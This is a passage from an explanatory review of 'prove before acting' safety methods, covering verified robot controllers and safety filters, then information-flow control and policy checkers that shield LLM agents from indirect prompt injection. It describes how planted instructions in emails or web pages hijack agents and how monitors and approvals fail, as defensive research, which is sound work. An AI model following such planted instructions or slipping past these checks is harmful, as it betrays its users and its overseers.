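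The agent aims to match its mentor's performance, so a mediocre mentor sets a low target. Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can do better, and approach the best possible reward, if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. Her result assumes a world with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses. The guarantee doesn't apply if the mentor is so cautious that they never take the best action.

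Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor. It can commit to an action or abstain, and abstaining earns nothing and teaches it nothing. Suppose all 100 of its situations are equally unfamiliar, and committing either always earns 1 or always loses 99. No strategy does well in both worlds, because committing even once in the bad one loses 99 and never committing in the good one forgoes 100. If situations instead come from a fixed distribution and similar ones have similar rewards, the agent can commit in situations close to familiar ones, stop where the evidence shows harm, and commit in less familiar situations when it has more time. Its average loss then approaches zero.

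## Robots whose every move must be verified

A robot's designers usually know more about its surroundings than the learning agents in the previous section did. The designers can measure how well its brakes work and assume a maximum walking speed for pedestrians. With such a model, a computer can check each move before the robot makes it, so the robot doesn't have to learn by trial which moves are fatal.

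### How a controller checks one move

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a check works. The controller has a set of safe states, such as all the positions and speeds at which a drone meets its safety requirements. Its model includes disturbances such as wind, and assumes only that each one stays within fixed limits. For a proposed action, the controller calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in afterwards given those limits.

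The exact reachable set is usually too hard to compute, so the controller uses a simpler, larger set that contains it. The check is still sound but no longer complete. The controller can reject a safe action because the larger set includes unsafe states that the robot could never reach.

The controller must also check beyond the next step. A car one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but at 100 km/h it will, whatever the driver does. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. To avoid such states, the controller can compute a control invariant set in advance. This is a set of states that the robot can always stay within, whatever disturbances occur. The controller then allows only actions that are certain to end inside that set. Alternatively, it can predict several steps ahead and check that a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, would end in a state where the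 robot can stay safely.

A robot that starts with a verified fallback always has one. Each action that passes the check leaves the robot with a new fallback, and if the next check fails, the robot carries out the fallback it already has. *SanDRA* (2025) applies this method to a car whose driving decisions come from a language model, and computes a fail-safe plan in parallel with every decision.

The guarantee depends on the model and the sensors. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the robot has to observe its own state to within a known error. They add that no robot can stop people from running into it, so designers often settle for a weaker condition called passive safety, which only requires the robot to be at rest when any collision happens.

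### Why a wider margin forbids more actions

Suppose a robot chooses a speed v for the next half-second, and must then be able to stop before it meets a person d metres ahead. Its brakes reduce its speed by at least b metres per second every second. The person may walk towards it at up to u metres per second, and keeps walking until the robot has stopped. The controller can prove v safe only if

0.5v + v²/(2b) + u(0.5 + v/b) ≤ d

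The first term is the distance the robot covers before it brakes, the second is its braking distance, and the third is how far the person may walk in the meantime. The provable actions are all speeds from zero up to a limit, which the table gives in metres per second.

| What the controller allows for | Limit with the person 10 m away | Limit with the person 2 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Braking of 4 m/s², person stands still | 7.2 | 2.5 |
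| Braking of 2 m/s², person stands still | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Braking of 4 m/s², person walks at up to 1.5 m/s | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Braking of 2 m/s², person walks at up to 1.5 m/s | 4.1 | 0.9 |

Allowing for both weak brakes and a walking person lowers the limit by 43% at 10 metres and by 65% at 2 metres. At 0.75 metres, the controller cannot prove any forward movement safe, because the person could cover that distance before the robot starts to brake.

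A narrower margin lets the robot move faster but can make the proof worthless. A robot might travel at 7.2 m/s on the assumption that its brakes can slow it at 4 m/s². If the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², the robot needs about 16 metres to stop and hits a person standing 10 metres away.

Designers also choose how hard the car brakes in its fallback maneuver. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that gentle braking is more comfortable for passengers but takes longer, so the controller has to predict further ahead and becomes more conservative. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. Harder braking causes passengers little discomfort overall if the car rarely uses its fallback.

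### Three ways to correct an unproved action

Many robots learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, and a learning agent will often propose actions that the controller cannot prove safe. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods of dealing with them:

- Action replacement substitutes a provable action, which may be a random one or the fallback.
- Action projection substitutes the provable action closest to the one the agent proposed.
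- Action masking removes unproved actions beforehand, so the agent chooses only among provable ones.

Suppose an agent chooses between speeds of 2, 4 and 6 m/s with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the controller can prove only the two lower speeds safe. The methods then give different behaviour:

| Method | Brakes | Drives at 2 m/s | Drives at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a random provable speed | 0% | 45% | 55% |
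| Replacement with the fallback | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Projection | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Masking | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Projection stays closest to the action the agent chose, but it can hinder learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes "action aliasing", in which many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and earn the same reward. If an agent proposes 6 m/s and then 60 m/s, and both become 4 m/s, it cannot tell from its reward that the first proposal was closer to the safe speed. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that projection can remove the gradient, which a learning program uses to work out which way to adjust, and leave the program stuck indefinitely. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the controller steps in.

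Masking is easy when the list of actions is short. With continuous controls, the whole set of provable actions is hard to describe, and a simplified description may omit some of them. Replacement needs only one provable action at a time.

### The 2022 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and holding a small drone near a target point despite random disturbances. The drone could move only in a vertical plane. They used five standard learning algorithms, with ten training runs of each. Every method relied on the same control invariant set.

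No verified agent violated the safety condition. The table shows results for drones trained with three of the algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better, and "replacement" means a random provable action.

| | PPO, continuous controls | TD3 | PPO, fixed list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without verification | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.11 |
| Violation rate without verification | 94% | 95% | 0% |
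| Reward with replacement | −0.39 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Reward with projection | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| Reward with masking | −0.43 | −0.16 | −0.25 |
| Steps changed by replacement | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Steps changed by projection | 47% | 26% | 46% |

A fourth algorithm, SAC, had a violation rate of 96% without verification. Replacement raised its reward from −0.88 to −0.15 while changing 5% of its steps, and projection raised it to −0.20 while changing 52%.

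Replacement had the best mean reward across the five algorithms, −0.18 against −0.24 for projection, although projection or masking beat it with some of them. Adding a penalty for each intervention helped further. With the fixed list of actions and the penalty, projection changed 2% of steps instead of 46%, and its reward rose from −0.34 to −0.24. With the same penalty, replacement reached −0.11, as good as the agent without verification.

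These large gains are consistent with the earlier result that a restriction cannot help an agent with correct beliefs, because the unverified agents had to learn how a drone flies from experience, whereas the designers gave the controller a model of its flight. The safety condition also fit the goal, since a drone that strays far from its target earns little reward anyway. When the actions came from a fixed list, the unverified PPO agent had already learned to fly safely, and no form of verification improved its reward. On the easier pendulum task, most agents ended with similar rewards whether or not a controller checked them.

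Both tasks were small. The drone has six state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues report that one of their geometric calculations becomes too computationally demanding for larger systems.

### Newer measurements on cars and robot arms

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that verification need not reduce long-run performance. A safety filter is a program that overrides unsafe actions, and the result is for a perfect one, which intervenes only when an action could lead to a state where the robot's safety can no longer be guaranteed. An agent that learns with this filter in place can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

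Two features of the theorem favour verification. It assumes a perfect filter, one that is both sound and complete, so the robot never has to give up a safe action because it can't be proved safe. It also uses the best risk-free policy as its comparison, which leaves out any extra work a robot could do by accepting a very small risk.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. The first used a neural network to classify states as safe or unsafe. Agents using it committed some violations, but fewer than agents without a filter. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car would come safely to a stop. Agents using this filter committed no violations in any run and earned at least as much reward as unfiltered agents.

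In 2026, researchers added filters to robot arms that follow spoken or written instructions. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested an arm that had to complete a task without disturbing a nearby object. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five imaginary ellipsoids and the object with another. It then changes each command as little as possible to keep the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's, which is a form of projection.

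| Share of episodes | Moving object, no filter | Moving object, filter | Still object, no filter | Still object, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object disturbed | 65.6% | 27.3% | 83.4% | 25.2% |
| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 61.6% |
| Task completed, object undisturbed | 29.4% | 50.4% | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Task unfinished, object undisturbed | 5.0% | 22.3% | 1.5% | 21.9% |

The arm completed about as many tasks with the filter as without it, but the filter also led to many episodes in which the arm avoided harm without finishing its task. With a moving object, the filter prevented 38.4 disturbances per 100 episodes and reduced the number of completed tasks by 1.5. It is therefore worth having if a disturbance does more than about 4% as much harm as a completed task does good. In a small test on a physical arm, the filter reduced contacts with the object from 11 to 3 in 16 episodes,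 and completed tasks from 13 to 11.

Agarwal's filter falls well short of the strict proof rule. It estimates the object's position from camera images, and in 6 of 624 episodes it guarded the wrong object. When it can find no safe command, it lets the original command through, whereas the strict rule would require a fallback. Better vision would solve only part of the problem, because in one test the arm disturbed the object in 22.4% of episodes when the filter used the camera, and still did so in 18.4% when the filter was given the object's exact shape and motion.

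The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole robot arm and anything it is holding. It raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the arm completed more tasks than without it. An arm that avoids obstacles may be less likely to get caught on them. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that filters given exact information about the scene consistently let robots complete more tasks than filters that relied on cameras, with similar or fewer collisions.

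### Why verified robots can learn faster

In many training environments, a crash ends the episode. Suppose an untrained robot has a 5% chance of crashing at each step. Only about 0.6% of its episodes will last beyond step 100, so it needs roughly 170 attempts to practise the later part of a task once, while a robot with a filter that blocks every crash reaches that part in every episode.

A filter also leaves an agent fewer actions to try, which can speed up learning. In one of Oh and colleagues' tasks, a car earned more the faster it drove around a circle inside a square wall. Agents with the stop-checking filter learned this task much faster and ended with a higher reward, probably because faster driving makes crashes more likely and the filter prevented them. The filter made less difference to learning speed in a second task, where the car had to reach a goal among pillars and could often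 take a direct route without hitting anything. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, verified agents started with better rewards and learned about as fast as the others or faster.

An overcautious filter can keep an agent from discovering good actions. Blocking unsafe actions may also keep the agent from learning how its environment works. An agent trained with a filter may still propose dangerous actions, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

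### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd may be unable to prove that any useful move is safe. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or takes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

One cause is that uncertainty about where people will be grows the further ahead the controller predicts. Suppose people stand on a square grid, one per square metre, and each can walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction. No point on the floor is more than 0.71 metres from the nearest person, so within half a second somebody could reach any spot. Beyond that time, the controller cannot prove that any place will still be free, even if nobody intends to move.

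More accurate predictions help in sparse crowds but don't solve the problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot. If the robot knows exactly where each person would walk without it there, it correctly concludes there is no gap. But people make room for each other, and would make room for the robot too if it kept going.

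Trautman and Krause address the problem by predicting the paths of the robot and the people together. The planner starts with the paths each would probably take alone, then lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close. Combinations in which the robot goes ahead and people step aside remain probable, and the robot follows its own path from a likely combination.

Trautman tested this idea in 488 runs in a busy university dining hall. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. Neither planner required proof before acting, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect of requiring it, but it shows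 that leaving more room for people can make a robot less safe.

### What cooperation does to the guarantee

A worst-case proof holds whatever people do, provided they stay within the assumed speed limit. A cooperative planner is safe only if people make room as predicted, and some won't because they are looking at their phones. If one person in 1,000 fails to react and the robot passes 500 people a day, it will meet at least one such person on about 39% of days. The robot then needs enough space to brake, which the worst-case check would have guaranteed.

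Designers can combine the two approaches by letting a less cautious planner propose a path and checking a fallback separately. *CoCoNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction, the statistical method behind SafeCommit's certificates, to draw no-go regions around pedestrians. Its planner treats avoiding these regions as a strong preference. A separate check then accepts the planned path or switches to a certified fallback. Because the regions have a set error rate, the guarantee about pedestrians is a statistical certificate, not a proof.

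*HumanHalo* (2025) gives a worst-case safety argument for a drone that flies near people, but the argument assumes that the drone's prediction covers everything a person might do and that after each safe step the drone can find another. The drone found a next safe step in all the normal test runs, which supports the second assumption but doesn't prove it.

Robots with newer filters can get through moderate crowds without freezing. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) compared a learned filter with four planners in simulated crowds of 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians, with 100 scenarios for each crowd size. The robot with the filter succeeded more often, by a margin that grew with crowd size, and its routes were about as long as the others'. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) cautions that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report how dense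 the simulated crowd was or test the robot in denser crowds than it trained in.

### When stopping is unsafe

The stop-checking filter had no violations partly because a stationary car was always safe in Oh and colleagues' simulator. Stopping on a motorway may be unsafe. A driver travelling at 25 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 90 metres to stop. If a robot car's fallback is to halt in its lane just beyond a bend, and drivers behind can see only 60 metres ahead, this fallback causes a crash.

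The fallback therefore has to end somewhere the vehicle can safely remain, such as the hard shoulder, and the controller has to prove that the vehicle can get there. A drone has to reach a landing place before its battery runs out. These manoeuvres take longer than braking and leave more time for disturbances, so the controller can prove fewer actions safe.

The strict rule also loses more points when the default action is unsafe. With the opening example's payoffs of +10 and −200, an unproved action is worth taking if its chance of harm is below 4.8% when stopping scores 0, but below about 29% when stopping scores −50 on average. In the second case, a robot under the strict rule would still stop when an unproved move had only a 10% chance of harm, and would score 39 points less on average than if it had moved.

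## Software agents with provable limits on data flow

A robot's controller can prove a move safe because engineers can model brakes and floors, but nobody has a comparable model of how a language model will react to a piece of text. An AI office assistant might read incoming email and also be able to send messages, make payments and change records. An outsider can plant instructions in an email, hoping the assistant will follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Training and filters make such attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out.

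In information-flow control, the software around the model records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and permits an action only if those records satisfy a fixed rule. This doesn't require predicting what the model will do. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics for ordinary computer systems in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

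### How labels decide what the agent may do

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" for data such as the user's own request and "untrusted" for data such as the body of an email from outside. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

When the agent combines data, the result's labels keep the restrictions on every input. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. Because it is hard to tell which part of a language model's context (the text it has been given so far) influenced its answer, the answer gets the labels of the whole context. One untrusted email in the context therefore makes every later decision untrusted.

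Before each tool call, which is the model's request to run an outside function such as a payment, an ordinary program checks the labels against two main rules:

- A call with consequences may go ahead only if the model chose it in a trusted context.
- A message may go out only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read the data behind it.

For most tools that send data, meeting either rule is enough, so a user can still share private data on purpose.

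In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The agent can't send that reply to Marco without asking. It could have done so if Priya had copied Marco in on her email.

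A successful check amounts to a short proof that the call obeys the rule, given the labels. Information-flow control is therefore a form of the strict proof rule, with a safety condition about where data comes from and where it goes. The check is sound if the labels are right, but it isn't complete. It blocks a harmless payment if the model read an untrusted email first, even if the email didn't influence the decision.

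### Hiding untrusted content in variables

FIDES avoids many of these refusals by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to forward the latest three emails to a colleague, the planner can pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading its contents. The context stays trusted, and the call passes the check.

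Some tasks need a model to read the text. To summarize emails, FIDES uses a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools, an arrangement Simon Willison proposed in 2023. This model reads the emails and stores its summary in another variable. A planted instruction might corrupt the summary, but it can't make the planner send money.

In other tasks, the right action depends on what the text contains, such as when the user wants a calendar entry only if somebody has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and show that to the planner. Designers may decide to let the planner act on the answer, because a single yes or no can't carry an instruction. They still have to limit how many of these answers the planner sees, since 20 of them can distinguish about a million alternatives. The planner can also open the variable and read the full text, but its context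 is then untrusted for the rest of the task.

### What the check proves

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of actions, changing the private data would not change the data an outsider can see. The property doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent books a clinic appointment only when a private test result is positive, the booking reveals the result. The timing of actions can also leak information.

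A stronger property, non-interference, would also cover the choice of actions. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private. CaMeL, a related system, has the model write its plan as a program before any untrusted data arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that untrusted data can still influence which branch of the plan runs.

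The guarantee against planted instructions assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, and that the labels and rules are correct. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature for developers. In that release, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, so an attack could pass every check if someone forgot to label a tool.

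The proof also doesn't cover the model's mistakes. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the agent had to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a payment suspicious by its size, without opening the variable that held the description, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success. If the payment had been the user's rent, the agent would have changed the password for no reason without breaking any rule.

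### FIDES's results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none against FIDES with its checks on. The next table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks using o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
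|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Labels and checks only | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, checks off | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| FIDES, checks on | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES's task completion rate was about 23 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. About 6 of those points come from the difficulty of working with variables, and the other 17 from the checks. A better model can reduce the loss from variables, as the change from GPT-4o to o1 did.

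The second part depends more on the tasks. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of tasks require the agent to decide what to do from untrusted text, such as a bill to be paid from a file. FIDES's scores are close to the share of tasks that don't require this (56.2% in banking and 57.1% in Slack). In most of the failures that Costa and colleagues examined with GPT-4o, the checks had worked as intended. This test left out restricted answers, such as yes or no, which might have let FIDES complete more of the blocked tasks.

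### Two measures of autonomy

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that deterministic defences of this kind lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that this figure comes from an uneven comparison. The protected agent works alone and fails the task if a call is blocked, while the unprotected agent may do anything, as if a person were there to approve every risky call. In practice, many agents stop and ask the user. GitHub's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code, for instance, can read files by itself but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

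Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, propose two measures:

- The task completion rate at k, or TCR@k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k human approvals per task. TCR@0 allows no approvals, and TCR@∞ allows any number.
- The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals over all the tasks it completes.

Suppose an agent has ten tasks. It finishes four without approval, three with one approval each, and two with three approvals each, and it fails the last. Its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 70%, its TCR@∞ is 90%, and its load is 9.

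On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model and no attacks, four agents scored as follows:

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| Basic flow control | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |

The effect of basic flow control on task completion depends on whether each agent may ask for approval. When the agent with basic flow control may not ask, its completion rate is 27.0 percentage points lower than that of an agent without flow control that may ask as often as it likes. If neither may ask, the agent with flow control has a completion rate 11.2 points higher. If both may ask without limit, they complete the same number of tasks, but the agent with flow control needs a third fewer approvals.

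The argument assumes that the alternative is an agent that asks for approval. An owner willing to let an unprotected agent act without approval would also get 62.5%, with no interruptions but with the risk of attack. For that owner, the 27-point loss is the right figure.

### Planning around the rules

Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, PRUDENTIA, uses the same checks as FIDES but also gives its planner the current labels and the rule for each tool. In FIDES, the planner may open a variable it didn't need to read and then no longer be allowed to make a payment. To open a variable, PRUDENTIA has to give a reason and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

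PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential call, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. When PRUDENTIA plans no consequential calls, it opens the text without asking anyone. In one test, it summarised the day's appointments and found a link for resetting a password without any approval.

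Endorsement makes the single decision more important, because a person who misses a planted instruction in the email removes the protection from all ten calls. Someone approving each call separately would have another chance to notice that one was wrong.

With GPT-5, a stronger model, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. The agent that asks about every consequential call completed 72.3% with unlimited approvals, so protection did not reduce task completion even in the comparison least favourable to the protected agent. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50.3% of tasks without approvals and PRUDENTIA 42.5%, because giving a model the rules helps only if it can plan with them.

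PRUDENTIA also uses more computing than basic flow control. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents, depending on the setting, which is roughly four to ten times as much. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

### Human approval as the default action

When a check fails, the agent can ask a person instead of giving up. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that defence systems for agents often do this. Asking by default can eliminate the loss caused by the strict proof rule.

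In the opening example at a 1% harm rate, an unproved action was worth 4.83 on average and the default was worth 0. Suppose the default is instead to ask a person, which reduces utility by 1, and that the person approves every safe action and stops 90% of the harmful ones. The default is then worth about 8.3, more than acting without approval, so requiring proof doesn't lower average utility.

This depends on an attentive reviewer. If the reviewer stops fewer than about 20% of the harmful actions, asking is worse than acting without asking. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. Flow control might make reviewers more careful by sending them fewer requests, but the experiments involved no people and so don't test this. The researchers counted the calls that broke a rule and assumed that a person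 would approve them whenever the agent went on to complete the task.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related operations into one request with clear limits, but lists both as open problems. In its own release, Microsoft describes approvals as coarse because the user sees which call broke a rule but not the full set of labels behind the refusal.

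### Helping the agent recover from a refusal

An agent whose action is refused can sometimes reach the same goal by a permitted route. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that lists possible remedies when it refuses a call, such as completing an earlier step or getting permission for that one call. An agent can also open a temporary branch to read untrusted text. The branch may return only values of a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list, and the main context keeps its labels if the designers have decided to trust such values. An instruction planted in that text can still make the branch return a false value.

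The researchers tested APPA on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios, with three recent models. The agents completed 88% to 90% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Control versions with permissive rules completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of runs. When they removed the remedies from the agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna, its completion rate fell from 88% to 35%. Without temporary branches, it fell to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case, so most of the drop in completion from checking came from leaving the agent no way to continue after a refusal.

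More precise tracking also prevents refusals. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reorder a shirt for its user. To check out, it needs a code from the user's email, where an advertisement tells it to buy another product as well. Under simple labels, reading the email would make the whole context untrusted and block the purchase. Checkers that look only at the call, without tracking data flow, can't tell which product the user wanted. The paper's system requires the product number to come from the matching entry in the user's order history, so it allows the shirt and blocks the other product.

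After a refusal, the system shows the agent which rule it broke and which records it may use. On AgentDyn, the benchmark that contains the shopping task, the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence, and no attacks succeeded. Across four benchmarks, however, between 0.2% and 14% of attacks succeeded. The system needs separate rules for each task. A language model drafted most of them, and people checked them. Some rules rely on a language model's judgement rather than a proof, for example about whether a file contains a secret key.

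### Results when an attacker is present

Most of the completion rates so far come from tests without attacks, where protection can bring little benefit. Across the four settings in Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks without attacks and 72% with them. FIDES completed 50% in both cases. Attacks reduced the gap from 34 to 22 percentage points, but the unprotected agent still finished more tasks in three of the four settings.

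On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, the protected agent did at least as well with every model. The tests take place on simulated copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion forum. Each test contains a planted instruction. Kolluri and colleagues compared PRUDENTIA with an unprotected agent, allowing both unlimited approvals:

| Model | GitLab, unprotected | GitLab, PRUDENTIA | Reddit, unprotected | Reddit, PRUDENTIA |
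|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.6% | 75.0% | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 85.4% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 72.9% | 72.9% | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| o4-mini | 64.6% | 72.9% | 36.1% | 63.9% |

The unprotected agent often lost track of its task after reading the planted text. Depending on the model and site, attacks diverted it in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests. PRUDENTIA's planner never saw that text, because the text was stored in variables, and no attack succeeded. Here the restriction helped the agent achieve more by withholding information it would have misused.

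The tasks were also unusually well suited to hiding text, because the agent only had to comment on a post or upvote it, and could do either without knowing what the post contained. PRUDENTIA therefore needed no approvals, while the unprotected agent would have needed between 1.0 and 3.7 per task. If a task had asked the agent to answer the question in a post, the agent would have needed the hidden text.

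Attack tests go out of date as models improve. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation partly because leading models now resist its planted instructions even without a defence. Such a test can measure how much a proof requirement reduces what an agent achieves, but not how much protection it adds. Real attackers can adapt, though, and Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers bypassed more than a dozen defences that offer no guarantee.

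Whether the checks are worth having depends largely on how often attacks occur. In the least favourable reading of the Bench-Corp results, APPA completes 4.5 fewer tasks and prevents 30 successful attacks per 100 tasks. That is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 15% as much harm as a completed task does good. If only one task in 100 contains an attack and the loss of completed tasks stays the same, the harm from a successful attack must be more than 15 times the good from a completed task. Leaking a customer database would easily do that much harm, but posting an unwanted comment might not.

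## Checking tool calls against written rules

Information-flow control can stop an airline's assistant from sending one passenger's details to another, but not from cancelling a non-refundable ticket at the passenger's request, because all the data involved in the cancellation is trusted. Companies write policies for such cases, such as requiring an agent to confirm a customer's identity before it changes an order. Many companies put the policy in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. A checker between the model and its tools can instead compare each proposed call with the rules and block any call that breaks one.

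### What a checker can guarantee

The checker may be a judge, a language model that reads the proposed call and decides whether it complies. A judge can apply any rule written in ordinary language, but it can be wrong, and nobody can prove a limit on how often. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) adds that a judge running on the same model as the agent shares the agent's blind spots.

A deterministic gate is ordinary code that checks a tool call using the company's records and always returns the same result for the same input. It reliably enforces the condition its programmers wrote, but it passes any mistake that the condition doesn't cover. In Afoud and Wu's pilot study of five questions, gates produced eight of the nine corrections without any extra model calls.

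A formal contract gives each tool a precondition, which must hold before the tool runs, and a postcondition, which its result must satisfy. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool. Its precondition is that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and its postcondition is that the tool returns a confirmation number.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote a customer-service policy in the proof language Lean. Their checker allows a tool call only if at least one rule permits it, it meets every requirement that applies, no rule forbids it, and no record needed for the decision is missing or malformed. They proved once that, for every possible history of calls, the checker's code gives exactly the answer the formal rules require, so it doesn't have to search for a proof each time the agent acts.

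Such a checker is sound and complete relative to its rules. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the checker examines one call and a finite set of records, not everything a program might do. An agent checked this way doesn't lose useful work by failing to find a proof in time, but it can lose work when a rule forbids something harmless, a record is missing, or the agent doesn't know how to continue after a refusal. The guarantee holds only if the records are accurate and every call with consequences goes through the checker.

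### A language model as the checker

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how a judge affects task completion. The study ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, through 2,970 episodes of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. In the checked version, the same model planned, acted and judged. It could revise a proposal it had rejected, but after three rejections in a row the last proposal went ahead anyway.

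The next table compares agents without a checker with agents whose judge had the policy rules. A "clean" success is a completed task in which a later audit found no violation.

| Model and setting | Success, no checker | Success, judge | Clean success, no checker | Clean success, judge | Token use with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
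| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The judge more than doubled the amount of text the models processed in most settings but hardly changed how many tasks they completed. Sah and colleagues report that it caught up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B in the retail setting. But one missed proposal is enough to spoil an episode. If an agent makes 12 non-compliant proposals and the judge has a 94% chance of catching each, at least one gets through about half the time.

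Sah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to agents failing to recover after a block. Recovery rates ranged from about 21% in airline tasks to almost zero in retail, although one of the retail figures is based on only three cases. But the models usually failed even in episodes without a rejection or a tool error, where they completed 21.3% of tasks. They completed 18.7% in episodes where the judge rejected something but no tool error occurred.

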